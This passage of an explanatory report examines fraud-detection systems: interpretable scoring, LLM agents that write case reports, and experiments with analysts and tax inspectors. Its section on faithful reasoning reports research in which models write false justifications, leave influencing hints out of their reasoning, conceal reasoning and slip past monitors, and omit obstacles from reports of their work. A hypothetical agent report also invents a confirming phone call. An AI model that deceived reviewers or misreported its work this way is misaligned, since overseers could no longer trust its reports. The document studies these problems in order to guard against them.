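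She also denies that complex models are generally more accurate. She argues that for data with meaningful columns, the difference in accuracy is often small or disappears once developers have cleaned the data and chosen good features. Her best-known example is a set of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

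Simple models make data errors easier to find because they use fewer inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 63% of cases with a hundred inputs will contain at least one error. With five inputs, the figure is about 5%, and a reviewer can check all five.

The results from Psychoula and colleagues give her partial support. On the scale where 0.5 is guesswork, their decision tree scored 0.706 and their gradient-boosted model 0.709. Logistic regression, the other easily read model, did far worse. However, a decision tree is readable only when it is small, and they don't give the size of theirs. They had also left out more than 400 features, which a complex model might have made more use of than a simple one. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues named their survey of bank fraud models after the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so people who work on fraud don't all agree that the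 trade-off is a myth.

Rudin argues that because many good models exist, a simple one is probably among them. But if equally accurate models flag different people for different reasons, the office has to justify its choice among them. A 2026 tutorial at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, makes this point and concludes that selecting a model can't be a purely technical matter of finding the most accurate one. People choosing an interpretable model can at least see how it decides whom to flag.

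If a scoring model is readable, an official, a councillor or a claimant's lawyer can notice that it adds points for low income, for example, and ask for that line to be removed. Readability doesn't make the score evidence, though, because low income is no sign of deceit. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model to screen welfare applications and still had to find out whom it flagged.

A more specific objection to Rudin is that fraud changes. Fraudsters adapt to whatever stops them, whereas people awaiting trial don't study the three rules to get round them. Psychoula and colleagues write that no perfect universal rule separates fraud from valid cases, and that spending patterns also shift for innocent reasons, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A short list of rules may therefore go out of date quickly, but a complex model trained on last year's frauds also goes out of date, and its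 owners may take longer to notice. An analyst can read a rule, see that criminals no longer behave that way, and rewrite it the same afternoon. The objection is stronger for schemes that nobody has seen yet, because no one can write a rule for those, and the anomaly detectors that might catch them are seldom simple.

Relations between cases are harder still for a simple model. Suppose that six accounts pass £900 from one to the next until it returns to the first, with a small deduction each time. A scorecard that assesses payments one by one would flag none of them, because no single payment is unusual. An analyst could write a rule for a ring of six, but the next ring may have nine accounts, or two branches, or a shop in the middle that also has real customers. Finding such patterns may well require a model that nobody can interpret. Checking one is much easier, because once the software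 has listed the six accounts and the dates, a reviewer can trace the payments on bank statements. Rudin's argument is therefore weaker when the system can return the evidence along with the score than when a complex model combines a hundred ordinary facts about one person and returns only a number.

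## Language models that write up the suspicion

Some newer systems try to supply the missing evidence with a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The model receives a flagged case, searches the organisation's records, choosing each next search itself, and writes a report that usually ends in a verdict. Developers call this kind of software an *agent*. For the roofing firm's invoice, the reviewer might get two paragraphs about a changed bank account instead of the number 0.87. But language models write false claims as fluently as true ones, so the reviewer has to check the report as well as the invoice.

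### An assistant for card fraud

Shuster and colleagues built the Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA, which an earlier version of their paper called FAA) for credit card alerts. It consists of several agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and it works in seven steps:

1. A planning agent receives the suspicious transaction and anything that earlier rounds have found.
2. It decides what to examine next.
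3. A coding agent writes and runs a program that extracts the relevant transactions, often as a chart or map.
4. A vision agent describes the patterns in the picture.
5. The planning agent interprets the findings and either starts another round or stops.
6. A report-writing agent lists everything found, then picks out the most important evidence.
7. A last agent reads the report and labels the transaction fraudulent or legitimate.

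In the paper's example, someone has used a card 500 miles from its owner's home. The system maps the past week's purchases and finds two clusters, one near the home and one near the suspicious purchase. It then starts another round to look at both places. Investigations took six or seven rounds on average.

The researchers tested FIA on two synthetic datasets because it needs readable details such as merchant names. Sparkov has 1.85 million transactions, of which 9,651 are fraudulent, and CCTD has more than 24 million. From each, they took 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate transactions. The reported precision and recall imply that FIA caught 246 of the 250 frauds in the Sparkov sample and wrongly flagged 6 legitimate transactions. In the CCTD sample, it caught 248 frauds and wrongly flagged 3 legitimate transactions.

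FIA's Sparkov error rates probably wouldn't hold for a reviewer's queue. The researchers sampled their legitimate transactions at random, so most were presumably ordinary purchases that no detector would have flagged, whereas a reviewer's queue is full of legitimate cases that look suspicious. If the rates did hold for the 5,750 flagged benefit claims in the earlier example, FIA would confirm 787 of the 800 frauds and wrongly confirm 119 of the 4,950 legitimate claims, raising precision from 14% to 87%.

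A second test used harder cases. It took the 1,500 transactions, out of about 500,000, that were closest to a detector's threshold and replaced the detector's answers with FIA's. The share of all frauds caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD, and false positives fell too. This is better evidence that the extra investigation helps, but the fraud was still simulated.

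No human investigator tested the reports. The researchers had no fraud expert, so they asked two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate the evidence. The models rated all of it as relevant and 65% to 76% of it as new information. A bank would still need to find out whether its analysts decide faster or more accurately with such a report.

### An agent that overruled the classifier

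Simulated fraud can be much too easy to detect. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) found an accidental giveaway in PaySim, a set of 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions. In 99.45% of the frauds, the change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent almost exactly, compared with 21.3% of legitimate transactions. A model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks frauds above other cases, was 0.998 with the sender's balances included and 0.768 without them. The result doesn't show that Sparkov or CCTD has a similar flaw, but it is a good reason to wait for tests on real transactions.

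After removing the giveaway, Sharma built a pipeline around a classifier made of many decision trees. One version added network features, such as the number of different people who had sent money to an account. Another added an anomaly signal. Neither improved the ranking of frauds across the whole test set. But in a separate experiment with invented fraud rings, the version with network features caught all 39 ring transactions in the test data, while the basic classifier caught 30. Other transactions from the same rings were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the network features would detect a new ring.

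Transactions with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 could be passed to an agent that ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Its four tools returned the transaction's details, the classifier's score with its five largest Shapley attributions, the network around the two accounts, and the distances to the most similar known frauds and legitimate transactions. The agent had to use at least two of these tools and then return "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with a written rationale.

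Sharma tried the agent on 60 such cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent was right in 39, while calling every case with a classifier score of at least 0.5 a fraud was right in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight cases, all of which the agent called "not fraud" despite a score above 0.5. Two of these were legitimate, but the other six were frauds that the classifier had caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the test does not establish that the agent is worse. It also gives no sign that the agent is better, though a bank would be paying for an improvement.

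The written rationales were coherent even when the verdict was wrong. In one fraudulent transaction, someone withdrew 411,566.70 through an account that had started with a zero balance and received money from nine senders. The classifier's score was 0.677. The agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but concluded that the transaction was legitimate because the nearest legitimate example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072).

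All eight disagreements rested on the same comparison of distances. This comparison is a weak argument if legitimate examples far outnumber frauds, because the larger pool is more likely to contain a close match to any transaction. A hurried reviewer could easily miss this, because "more similar to known legitimate transactions" sounds like a sensible reason.

Sharma did not test the system with fraud analysts either, and tried only one language model with one set of instructions. The paper plausibly attributes the poor result to a lack of independent evidence, since all the agent's tools drew on the same classifier and data. An agent that could also search a company register or a supplier's correspondence might do better, because it could find facts missing from the classifier's data.

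### What a case report can claim

A case report on the roofing firm's invoice can explain why the model flagged it or give evidence that it is suspicious. "The system flagged this invoice because the bank details changed" is a claim about the scoring model, so checking it means testing the model. "The bank details changed nine days before the invoice, and the new account is in another name" describes evidence that a reviewer can check in the supplier's file and with the bank. That evidence is a reason for suspicion even if the model flagged the invoice for its amount.

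FIA's report covers only the evidence about a transaction. It can't explain what produced the detector's score, because FIA's first round starts with the transaction alone. Sharma's agent receives the score and its attributions, so its rationales can mix evidence about the account, such as its nine senders, with claims about the classifier, such as which feature raised the score.

The argument from evidence is usually more useful for deciding what to do about the invoice. It does not help much to fix the scoring model, because a sound report on the bank account could clear the invoice without correcting the firm's duplicate supplier number.

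The language model may also have reached its verdict for reasons missing from its report. Suppose it treats a claimant as suspicious because of a foreign surname, but its report cites two late forms and a change of address. Every fact in the report could be correct, and the reviewer would still be reading a one-sided selection. Links to records would not reveal this, so it matters whether the model's written reasoning reflects what led to its verdict.

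### Whether written reasoning is faithful

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test these steps by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the steps mention the hint.

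Anthropic ran such a test in April 2025. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

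Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the criteria for acknowledgement were broader. On the same cases, one method of judging acknowledgement gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. Because the figures depend so much on the method, they are poor estimates of how often a fraud report would omit an influence, but every version of the test found omissions.

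Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%. A fraud agent may well find hints like the last two in a case file, since a risk score is an outside opinion and the file may include an earlier finding against the same person. These experiments did not include fraud files, but an office could run the same test by giving its agent identical cases with and without the score.

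A reviewer may also see only the finished report, without the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares models' reasoning with their answers in 10,506 cases where they had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases but never in its answers. The study searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can miss a paraphrase or match by accident. Even so, auditors have a better chance of finding what influenced a verdict if the office keeps the reasoning with the report.

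Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, an agent might examine a bank account because of a risk score, find a real discrepancy and report it without mentioning the score. The written steps would still show how it got from the account to the verdict. Exame reports that, for at least some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The objection is fair, so the hint test probably exaggerates the problem, but the objection doesn't apply to the false justifications that Anthropic found.

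### What developers reported in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI had encouraging results in related tests of whether models can change their written reasoning on request. It would be hard for a model that can't do this to hide anything in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the tests, one of which required a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

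This had changed by September. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), so they can be compared with each other but not with the March result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A bank wouldn't give its fraud agent such instructions, so the results show what written reasoning can conceal but are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary work.

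Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, and that several safety experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer follow the models' reasoning at all.

Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In a fraud investigation, an obstacle might be a company register that didn't load or a supplier who didn't answer the phone. A report that leaves it out makes the investigation look more complete than it was.

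Using a second language model to read the reasoning may not solve the problem. In a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. In other research, reading the reasoning helped find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The institute also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. An office that uses a second model as a checker should at least test whether it performs better with or without the reasoning.

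### Checking a fluent report

Suppose that the council's agent investigates the £18,400 roofing invoice and writes:

> The supplier's bank details changed nine days before this invoice. The supplier has confirmed the new account by telephone. Its last four invoices averaged £17,900, so this amount is normal. The invoice appears legitimate.

The report reads well, but nobody telephoned the supplier. If the council requires a link from each claim to a record, the gap is easy to see:

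| Claim | Linked record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details changed nine days earlier | Change log in the supplier's file | Supported |
| Supplier confirmed the account by telephone | None | Unsupported |
| Last four invoices averaged £17,900 | Ledger entries of £17,200, £18,900, £16,800 and £18,700 | Correct when recomputed |

Recomputing the average would catch an arithmetical mistake, but the average here is right, so recomputing it doesn't expose the invented call. Comparing the verdict with the classifier's score does help, because a score of 0.87 conflicts with "appears legitimate". That conflict sends the invoice to a reviewer. The reviewer can see from the missing link which sentence to doubt, and can then make the missing call.

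Sharma tried a rule of this kind, which sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma devised it after looking at those same cases, so it needs a test on new ones. The rule also can't catch mistakes that the agent and the classifier share. They agreed on 52 cases and were both wrong in 15 of them. The agent never used the "escalate" option to ask for help itself.

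An agent could also link to a real record that doesn't support its claim, such as one of a telephone call last year when the supplier rang about an unpaid bill. Software can check that the record exists and has a plausible date, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

Linking each claim to its source doesn't reveal what a report leaves out. If the agent had found a note that the supplier didn't answer the council's call and had left it out, every sentence in the report could still be correct. To find the omission, the reviewer would need a log of the agent's searches and their results, like the one Sharma's system keeps. The surrounding software can record this log automatically, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the language model to describe its own work accurately.

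## Experiments with professional fraud analysts

Unlike the reports from FIA and Sharma's agent, feature attributions have been tested several times with human reviewers. Four studies published between 2019 and 2026 compared people's decisions with and without them. The early studies left open the possibility that attributions help, but the later ones made that seem unlikely.

### Students and simplified alerts

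Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked whether Shapley attributions help people tell true alerts from false ones. They had good reason to expect this, because a nonsensical attribution should make a reviewer doubt the alert, and a sensible one might point to a detail the reviewer had overlooked.

The 159 participants were mainly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the alerts had nothing to do with fraud. In the first experiment, a model had predicted from five census facts that a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether it was right. They saw ten cases twice, first with the facts and the model's score, then with a chart of the attributions added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. A further test indicated that any real difference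 was smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence that the chart had little or no effect on accuracy than a failure to find a difference would be. The chart didn't make the task feel easier either.

People who see the same case twice may stick to their first answer. The second experiment therefore showed each case once, and only one of the two groups saw the chart. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, judged predictions of whether school pupils would pass mathematics, based on 13 facts about each pupil. Again the chart made no significant difference to accuracy, but this time the margin of error was so wide that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

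The attribution chart changed what people thought about but did not improve their answers. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants with a chart mentioned the number of absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. When the undergraduates explained their decisions, they cited the model's score more than anything except the facts of the case. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying because such scores are often badly calibrated, meaning that a prediction with a score of 0.8 may not be right eight times in ten.

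Students guessing at incomes have little expertise to help them use an explanation. A fraud analyst who reads that the delivery address is new may know from experience what usually follows, so the result for students could easily understate how much explanations help analysts.

### Three analysts at an online retailer

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on real payments to an online retailer, using the retailer's working model and three professional analysts who knew the system well. The retailer's software decides clear cases automatically and sends only the uncertain ones to people.

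The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP, or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for models built from decision trees. The screen described the six most important features in ordinary words, in red if they raised suspicion and in green if they lowered it. The researchers had chosen the payments so that about half were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

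| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

Professional analysts who saw the score without explanations did about as well as chance. Explanations appeared to recover some of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues reported that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone, by 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points, but their tests did not find the improvement statistically significant. They had planned the sample to detect differences of about 15 points. The smaller gains may be real, but the experiment was too small to establish them.

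The faster decisions are also hard to interpret because the stages came in a fixed order, and the analysts had already practised on 200 payments before they saw the score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later measured the effect of practice separately and found that it shortened reviews considerably. Practice may therefore explain some of the 15 seconds that the analysts saved when the score appeared.

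The methods often listed different features for the same payments. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of these appeared in nearly 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly, which is understandable because a reason that appears on almost every flag can't help them tell one flag from another.

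The largest problem was the artificial share of fraud, which the researchers picked for convenience and which partly determines the ranking in the table. With the data alone, the analysts caught about 36% of the frauds and wrongly rejected about 16% of the good payments. With LIME, they caught 27% and wrongly rejected 10%. If half of all payments are fraudulent, the analysts are more accurate with the data alone. If only 15% are fraudulent and the analysts behave the same way, they are more accurate with LIME, at 80% or 81% correct compared with about 77% for the data alone.

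### The same analysts with a realistic queue

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024, first posted in 2022) gave the same three analysts at the same retailer payments they had not seen before. The researchers kept the real fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and increased the sample to 500 payments for each kind of screen.

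They also let the analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague when they were unsure, as they do at work. The senior colleague may investigate further or contact the customer. In the 2021 experiment, analysts had to either accept or reject the payment.

Two of the screens were placebos. One listed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the time of the order or the last two digits of the internet address. If analysts do better with SHAP than with the score alone, but do just as well with the random list, the benefit can't come from the content of the SHAP explanation. It may come from analysts looking more carefully when they have a list to read.

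### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a shop loses more by sending a thief a television than by turning away a customer who wanted socks. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what the shop would have earned without mistakes. They call this *percent dollar regret*, and lower is better. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the calculation is:

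regret = (0.8 × value of good orders rejected + 3 × value of frauds accepted) ÷ (4 × value of all good orders)

The 4 stands for the price of a good order plus an assumed three times as much in later purchases. Rejecting a good order costs only 0.8 of its value because many customers will pay another way or come back later. Accepting a fraudulent order costs three times its value because the shop refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it may also attract more thieves or a penalty from the card processor.

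Suppose three analysts each review the same twelve orders of $100, of which ten are good and two are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 4 × $1,000, or $4,000. Each analyst makes two mistakes:

| Mistakes | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects two good orders | 83% | $160 | 4% |
| Rejects one good order, accepts one fraud | 83% | $380 | 9.5% |
| Accepts both frauds | 83% | $600 | 15% |

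The accuracy is the same in every row, but accepting both frauds costs nearly four times as much as rejecting two good orders. The loss also depends on the size of each order. If the one accepted fraud in the middle row had been worth $500, the loss would have been $1,580 and the regret 39.5%. A few expensive orders can change the result considerably, so even 500 payments give a fairly rough estimate.

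The weights reflect a judgement about one retailer's business. A retailer more concerned about offending customers would raise the 0.8 weight and might then prefer a different screen.

### What the realistic test found

Explanations brought no significant improvement over the score alone:

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 seconds |
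| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 seconds |

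Regret was lower with random features than with any of the three real methods, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. This threshold is looser than the usual one in twenty, which makes a real benefit easier to detect, but they still found none.

LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret. With LIME, the analysts rejected the fewest good orders but let through more fraud than with the score alone, and a missed fraud costs the shop much more than a rejected good order. An analyst who accepted every payment would be 85% accurate, higher than any row in the table, but would also have a worse regret, about 13% if frauds and good orders are worth the same on average.

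The share of frauds caught fell from 49% with the score to about 40% with explanations. But each row covers only about 75 frauds, so the gap amounts to seven or eight payments and could also be due to chance.

The clearest drawback of the explanations was that they slowed reviews. SHAP added 16 seconds to the average review and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant increases. LIME added six seconds, which was not significant. For a team that reviews 1,000 payments a day, an extra 16 seconds each would add up to nearly four and a half hours. Practice can't explain the slower reviews, because the analysts saw the screens with explanations last, when practice should have made them faster.

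The analysts also said they were more confident when they had an explanation. If they had acted on that confidence, they would probably have referred fewer payments to senior colleagues. They referred between 2.6% and 3.2% with the three real explanation methods, compared with 2.2% with the score alone, and the difference was not significant.

When analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points in the 2021 study but rose by more than five in this one. The rise came mainly from analysts accepting more payments, most of which are legitimate. Regret barely changed. On this evidence, the score saved analysts time but did not improve their decisions, and even the time saving is uncertain because the stages ran in a fixed order.

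Amarasinghe and colleagues say the 2021 study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, which is more than that study's tests supported. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than it appears. The 2021 study found a possible benefit under artificial conditions, and the second study did not find one under realistic conditions.

### Eight versions of the same explanation

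The retailer's analysts may have been looking at the wrong kind of attribution. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley attribution, which differ in how they fill in absent features, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. Participants saw some cases without any explanation. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so practice could not favour one of them, as it could in the retailer's experiment, where the order was fixed.

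In other respects, the experiment was further from an analyst's daily work. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Only one of the five datasets, a set of real card payments, was about fraud. The others concerned income, health risks in pregnancy and two kinds of credit. Participants decided whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

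None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and even the highest was imprecise. If participants were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the result for that version would be compatible with anything from about 65% to 80%. The highest of eight estimates is also probably due in part to chance.

Confidence rose with three of the versions, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The other five had smaller effects, down to almost none (1.02). An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If participants without an explanation called their confidence "strong" in 40 cases out of 100, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.55 gives 1.03, or about 51 cases out of 100. If they had started at 10 cases, they would end at about 15. The increase in confident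 decisions is therefore smaller than 55%, but an odds ratio of 1.55 can still move many cases from "moderate" to "strong".

### Why confidence matters

If reviewers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, an office can use their confidence to decide which cases to check again. Suppose a supervisor checks every decision except those that the reviewer calls "strong", and that 30% of decisions are wrong, whatever the reviewer's confidence. Without explanations, 40 decisions in 100 go unchecked and 12 of them are wrong. With explanations, 51 go unchecked and about 15 are wrong. The reviewers make the same number of mistakes either way, but the supervisor catches fewer of them when there are explanations. In practice, confident decisions are probably right more often than others, so fewer of the unchecked decisions would be wrong than in this example.

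A confident reviewer may also stop looking sooner or write a firmer note in the file. An official who later reads "clearly fraudulent" won't know that the reviewer's certainty came partly from a bar chart. These dangers are plausible, but the retailer's analysts showed no sign of them. They were more confident with explanations than without, but they took longer and asked for help about as often.

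Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe a severe risk of automation bias, which they infer from confidence rising while accuracy stayed the same. A more direct test would compare how often people accept wrong scores with and without an explanation.

Their results on the model's score are more worrying. For a given increase in the score's error, the odds of a correct decision fell to about a fifth (an odds ratio of 0.19), while the odds of a higher confidence rating fell only to four-fifths (0.80). Participants tended to go wrong when the model did, and they hardly noticed. Some of this must be because cases the model gets wrong are often difficult for people too, so it doesn't prove that the score misled them. Either way, a supervisor could not rely on reviewers to sense when the model had made a mistake.

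The usual technical tests of an explanation's quality did not predict whether people would find it useful. Developers often prefer attributions that concentrate on a few features because they expect these to be easier to understand. Participants rated the most concentrated version as confusing, even though it was also the best at picking out features that restored the model's confidence in its prediction. The version they found clearest treats all the features as unrelated, which is unrealistic for most data. A bank that chooses explanations by technical scores alone may well end up with ones its analysts dislike, and it would still have to test whether any of them help.

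### Few analysts and quick decisions

At most eight professional fraud analysts took part in the four studies, three at the retailer and five in the comparison of Shapley versions. With only three analysts, 500 decisions are weaker evidence than the same number from a larger group, because one analyst who ignores the charts affects a third of the results.

Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, employed six of the seven researchers on the 2021 study, four of the nine on its successor and five of the seven on the Shapley comparison. One of the three researchers on the student experiments worked at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. A software company would presumably rather report that explanations help its customers, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, though it may have affected which tasks and methods the researchers tested. Independent researchers would need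 a bank or retailer to lend them its analysts, which may explain why there are so few studies of this kind.

The analysts saw all the cases as rows of a table and usually took about a minute per payment, but a benefits inquiry can involve letters, interviews and several weeks of waiting. An explanation that saves no time on a one-minute decision might still keep a caseworker from requesting the wrong documents, and these experiments could not detect that.

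The retailer's queue was also unusual because it consisted mostly of payments with inconclusive scores. The model scores payments from 0 to 1,000, and the software normally accepts those below 500 and rejects those above 617 without human review. Explanations of inconclusive scores are of little use to analysts. They might be more useful in an office that sends its *highest* scores to people, because those scores result from features that the model weights heavily as evidence.

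The experiments were also short. At the average times in the table, the 3,500 reviews in the realistic test add up to about 61 hours, or about 20 hours per analyst. That may not be long enough for analysts to learn when an attribution deserves attention, and it is too short to find out whether people stop reading the attributions after a few months.

### The evidence already on the screen

None of these experiments tested reviewers who had only a score, so even if explanations made no difference, the results don't show that an office can give its reviewers a score alone. Every participant could see the facts of the case on every screen. The retailer's analysts had the billing and delivery addresses, the items ordered, the location of the customer's internet connection, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The students had the census facts. The explanations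 only told people which of these facts had influenced the model.

The realistic test suggests that the transaction data contributed most to the analysts' performance. Analysts who saw the data without the score had a regret of 9.5%, close to the 8.9% they reached with both. No one measured how they would have done with the score alone, but it is hard to see how they could have spotted any fraud.

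Suppose the reviewer of the roofing firm's invoice can already see the change of bank account beside the score. An explanation that the change raised the score would then add little, much as the attributions added little for the retailer's analysts. If the change is recorded only in a log that the reviewer would not think to open, the same explanation gives them a new fact. The experiments provide evidence about the first situation but very little about the second, which is the more common complaint about flags without reasons.

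They also tested only one kind of explanation, a list of features with their contributions. The participants never saw a path through a network of companies, a written case report, or a set of similar past cases with their outcomes. Research on computer security offers a hint that other kinds of support might work better. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an assistant that points people investigating possible network intrusions to the features that matter for each alert. Participants classified 65.4% of the alerts correctly without it and 86.5% when it gave its guidance once, and their average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Most of the improvement came from false alarms, which no participant recognised without help and 53.8% recognised with the guidance. That improvement would be the most useful one for a fraud office, because most of its flags are wrong.

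But the percentages in *ContextBuddy* are consistent with only about 50 decisions per condition, and the alerts came from network traffic. A second, iterative version of the assistant brought no gain. Accuracy went back to 65.4%, and again nobody recognised the false alarms.

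## Experiments with tax inspectors and other public officials

A tax inspector can often leave a flagged firm alone, whereas a retailer's fraud analysts have to decide on every payment that reaches them. Experiments with officials therefore also test whether a flag leads to a review. In Senegal, the tax administration let inspectors choose about half of the audits in participating offices and used a risk formula to choose most of the rest. For some randomly chosen audits, it also gave inspectors the main reasons for the firm's score.

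### How the formula chose firms

Until 2017, Senegalese inspectors chose every audit themselves, following a few rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe a formula they designed as an alternative. It combines firms' tax declarations with customs records, government payments and reports from business partners to find discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a conflict between two records of the same firm. For example, an importer might declare sales of 150 million CFA francs when customs recorded imports worth 200 million. An anomaly is behaviour that is unusual among similar firms, such as a very low profit margin.

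The last version of the formula used four discrepancies and six anomalies. A firm got one to ten points for each discrepancy, depending on the size of the discrepancy, and one point for each anomaly if it was in the most extreme tenth of its group. The formula added up the weighted points over four years of declarations, with slightly more weight on recent years. Discrepancies counted for more because an anomaly such as a low profit margin may only mean that the firm had a bad year.

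The researchers wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. They had tried a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which predicted past evasion about as accurately as the formula but was much harder to interpret. They gave inspectors a note listing the indicators and presented the formula at a workshop, so the inspectors knew how the system worked in general, even if they did not know why it had picked a particular firm.

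The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and may go on requesting information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector examines the firm's returns from the office, and the firm may never find out. The trial registration by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, gives the numbers:

| Who chose the firm | Full audits | Desk audits |
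|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 150 | 278 |
| Formula only | 151 | 285 |
| Both | 16 | 33 |
| Random draw | 0 | 202 |
| Total | 317 | 798 |

Inspectors chose firms first, without knowing which ones the formula would select, and the two selections seldom matched. Inspectors preferred large firms, and the firms they chose declared 53% more turnover on average than those the formula selected. This difference is unsurprising because the formula treats low declared sales as a warning sign.

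### Audits that never took place

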